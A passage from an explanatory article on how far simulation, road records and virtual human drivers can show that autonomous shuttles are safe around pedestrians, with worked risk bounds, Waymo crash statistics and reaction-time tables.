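Nobody has settled how approval tests should handle such uncertainty. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points still needing agreement at a May 2026 workshop on wider use of virtual testing in vehicle rules.

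### A limit that more runs can improve

A developer can do better by making sure that the simulation includes difficult behaviour, even if it gets the frequency wrong. Suppose that nearly every kind of real encounter also occurs in the simulation, and that none of these is more than k times as common on the street. Let ε be the share of real encounters that the simulation does not cover in this way. Then:

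real collision rate ≤ k × simulated collision rate + ε

If k is 10 and the shuttle completes 300,000 clean encounters, the first term is at most 10 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10,000. More runs now help because the simulation keeps producing the behaviour that matters.

This is a good reason to include people who freeze, turn back or step out without looking. Simulating them too often will usually make the estimate pessimistic, but the developer can correct it by reweighting the results once the true frequency is known. Reweighting can't account for behaviour that was never simulated.

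But if ε could be as high as 1 in 1,000, the limit for real encounters is still about 1 in 900 after those 300,000 runs, and more runs can never bring it below 1 in 1,000. To show that ε is no higher than that, the developer would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen real encounters and find that all were of a kind the simulation covers. The developer would also need evidence for k, which is harder to get for rare encounters than for common ones.

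### Four claims, from easiest to hardest to support

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The vehicle has a plausible fault | One collision or narrow miss that engineers can reproduce, evidence that a real person could behave that way, and a reason to think that better driving would have avoided it |
| One version is safer than another | Both versions in the same encounters, a difference too large to be chance, and the same order with several pedestrian models |
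| The collision rate is below a stated figure | The frequency of each kind of encounter at the site, a limit on how far simulated encounters differ from real ones, and enough independent runs |
| The vehicle is safe enough to deploy | A sound risk estimate, an acceptable level of risk, track and road tests, and monitoring after deployment |

A developer can often confirm a fault without knowing how realistic the rest of the simulated crowd is. If a simulated pedestrian steps back and the shuttle drives into him, engineers can repeat the encounter with a dummy on a track. The Grenoble researchers saw real people step back in front of cars, so nobody could dismiss the case as impossible.

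Comparing two versions takes more runs, but it doesn't require knowing the true collision rate. Suppose both drive through the same 3,000 encounters. In ten of them only the old version hits someone, and in two only the new one does. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that the new version is safer in that simulated crowd. The old version could still be safer on the street. The Leeds experiment found that the choice of simulated pedestrian changed how the tuned car drove, so a developer should repeat the comparison with pedestrians from another model, and look at delay and hard braking as well as collisions.

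A risk estimate needs evidence about the whole system, so the second term in the calculation has to cover differences in how people move and adapt to the vehicle, what the sensors detect and how the brakes respond.

The authority also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and to whom, before it can call a vehicle safe enough. Simulation results can only inform that decision. A shuttle that has 500 encounters a day could hit someone every two days and still meet a limit of one collision per 1,000 encounters. A low average could also hide a high risk for blind people, so the authority would have to decide whether to set a separate limit for them.

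### The developers' case for simulation

Developers have good reasons to rely on simulation despite these limits. Highways News points out that testing every possible driving scenario on public roads would be impractical and sometimes unsafe. Quirke puts simulation "at the core of any credible safety case". His company has a commercial interest in that view, but the number of possible scenarios supports much of it.

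If one person in 10,000 steps out without looking, a shuttle that encounters 500 people a day will meet such a person about once every 20 days. Four computers running in real time could simulate 10,000 ten-second encounters with such people in about seven hours, and nobody would be hurt if the shuttle reacted badly.

Repeatability may be even more valuable. No two encounters on a real street are identical, so a developer who changes the software cannot tell whether the change made the next pedestrian safer. A simulator can restore the same starting position and random errors. Developers can also rerun every past failure after each update to check that none has returned.

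Evidence from the road accumulates more slowly than evidence from simulation. To show that fewer than one encounter in a million ends in a collision, a developer needs about three million encounters without one. A shuttle with 500 encounters a day would take more than 16 years to reach that number, and its software would change many times before then. A large fleet can reach it much faster, but only if the authority has already allowed the fleet on the road.

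So the developers are right that road tests cannot replace simulation. But the three million encounters on the road involve a population of real people, which three million simulated ones lack.

### What Waymo's road record can show

Waymo's fleet can collect such evidence. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Those miles involved real sensors, brakes and people, so the result does not depend on a pedestrian model. That makes it much stronger evidence about ordinary driving than any simulated result described so far, although Waymo did the analysis itself.

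The record comes from the public roads where Waymo operates, most of which have lanes, signs or signals. An average over all those miles is weak evidence of how safe the cars are on a rare type of street. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over the same distance, one of them in a shared space. If Waymo's cars had five in shared spaces and 13 elsewhere, they would have had 82% fewer crashes overall but five times as many in shared spaces.

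Separate figures for those streets would solve this problem only if the cars had driven there enough. If one mile in 10,000 were in a shared space, 270 million miles would include 27,000 such miles. Even with no injury crashes over that distance, the 95% upper limit on the injury crash rate would be one every 9,000 miles, so the fleet's total mileage would provide only modest evidence about shared spaces.

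Monitoring after deployment can add to the evidence from virtual tests, particularly if the manufacturer counts near misses as well as injuries. The European Commission tested possible warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of people driving their own cars. Distance headway, the gap to whatever is ahead, scored 0.883 for distinguishing crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Time to collision scored 0.832.

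Those measures may work less well in a square. People in La Rochelle often passed alongside the shuttle, so it was normal for them to be close to it. An operator would first have to find out which close encounters in a shared space tend to precede injuries.

Monitoring also matters because people's behaviour may change after approval. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan has proposed requiring front and rear lamps to show when a vehicle is driving itself, and that about 70% of respondents in surveys in four countries supported making automated driving visible in some way. Such lamps could help pedestrians recognise a vehicle that is likely to stop for them. They could also make earlier recordings a worse guide to who will step out.

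### A virtual driver as a yardstick

Even a good driver cannot avoid every collision, so engineers can judge the vehicle by comparing it with a model of a human driver in the same situation. Dent (2026) reports in *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* that Waymo has built a virtual human driver called ReD to help its robotaxis avoid accidents, and has compared it to a "behavioral crash dummy". ReD stands in for a driver's behaviour, much as an ordinary crash dummy stands in for a human body.

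Such a model could help to give a practical meaning to the UN rules' competent and careful human driver. Suppose a person steps out 10 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h, and the vehicle can brake at 7 m/s². The result depends on how long the driver takes to react:

| Reaction time | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 5.0 m | Stops with 5.0 m to spare |
| 1.0 s | 7.8 m | Stops with 2.2 m to spare |
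| 1.5 s | 10.5 m | Hits the person at about 10 km/h |

An automated vehicle that hits the person has done worse than a driver who reacts in one second, but perhaps no worse than one who takes 1.5 seconds. The reaction time chosen therefore helps determine which collisions count as faults, and a manufacturer could make its vehicle look better by comparing it with a slow virtual driver.

Reaction time also covers only the last moments of an encounter. A careful driver in a crowded square might already have slowed to walking pace and would need much less room to stop. A benchmark for shared spaces would have to reproduce that anticipation and the small movements drivers use to show they are giving way.

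What counts as careful driving may also differ between places. Drivers in the Hamburg recordings gave way more often than those in Dalian, so a virtual driver fitted to one site would be a questionable standard for the other. Under draft UN guidance, manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept of a competent and careful driver and take national differences into account, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

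The comparison still depends on the simulated pedestrians. If they step aside for everyone, both the vehicle and the virtual driver will avoid collisions, and the vehicle will appear to meet the standard. If the two drive differently, errors in the pedestrians' behavior may not cancel out. A virtual driver that slows early may never rely on the simulated people jumping out of the way, while an automated vehicle that keeps going benefits every time they do.
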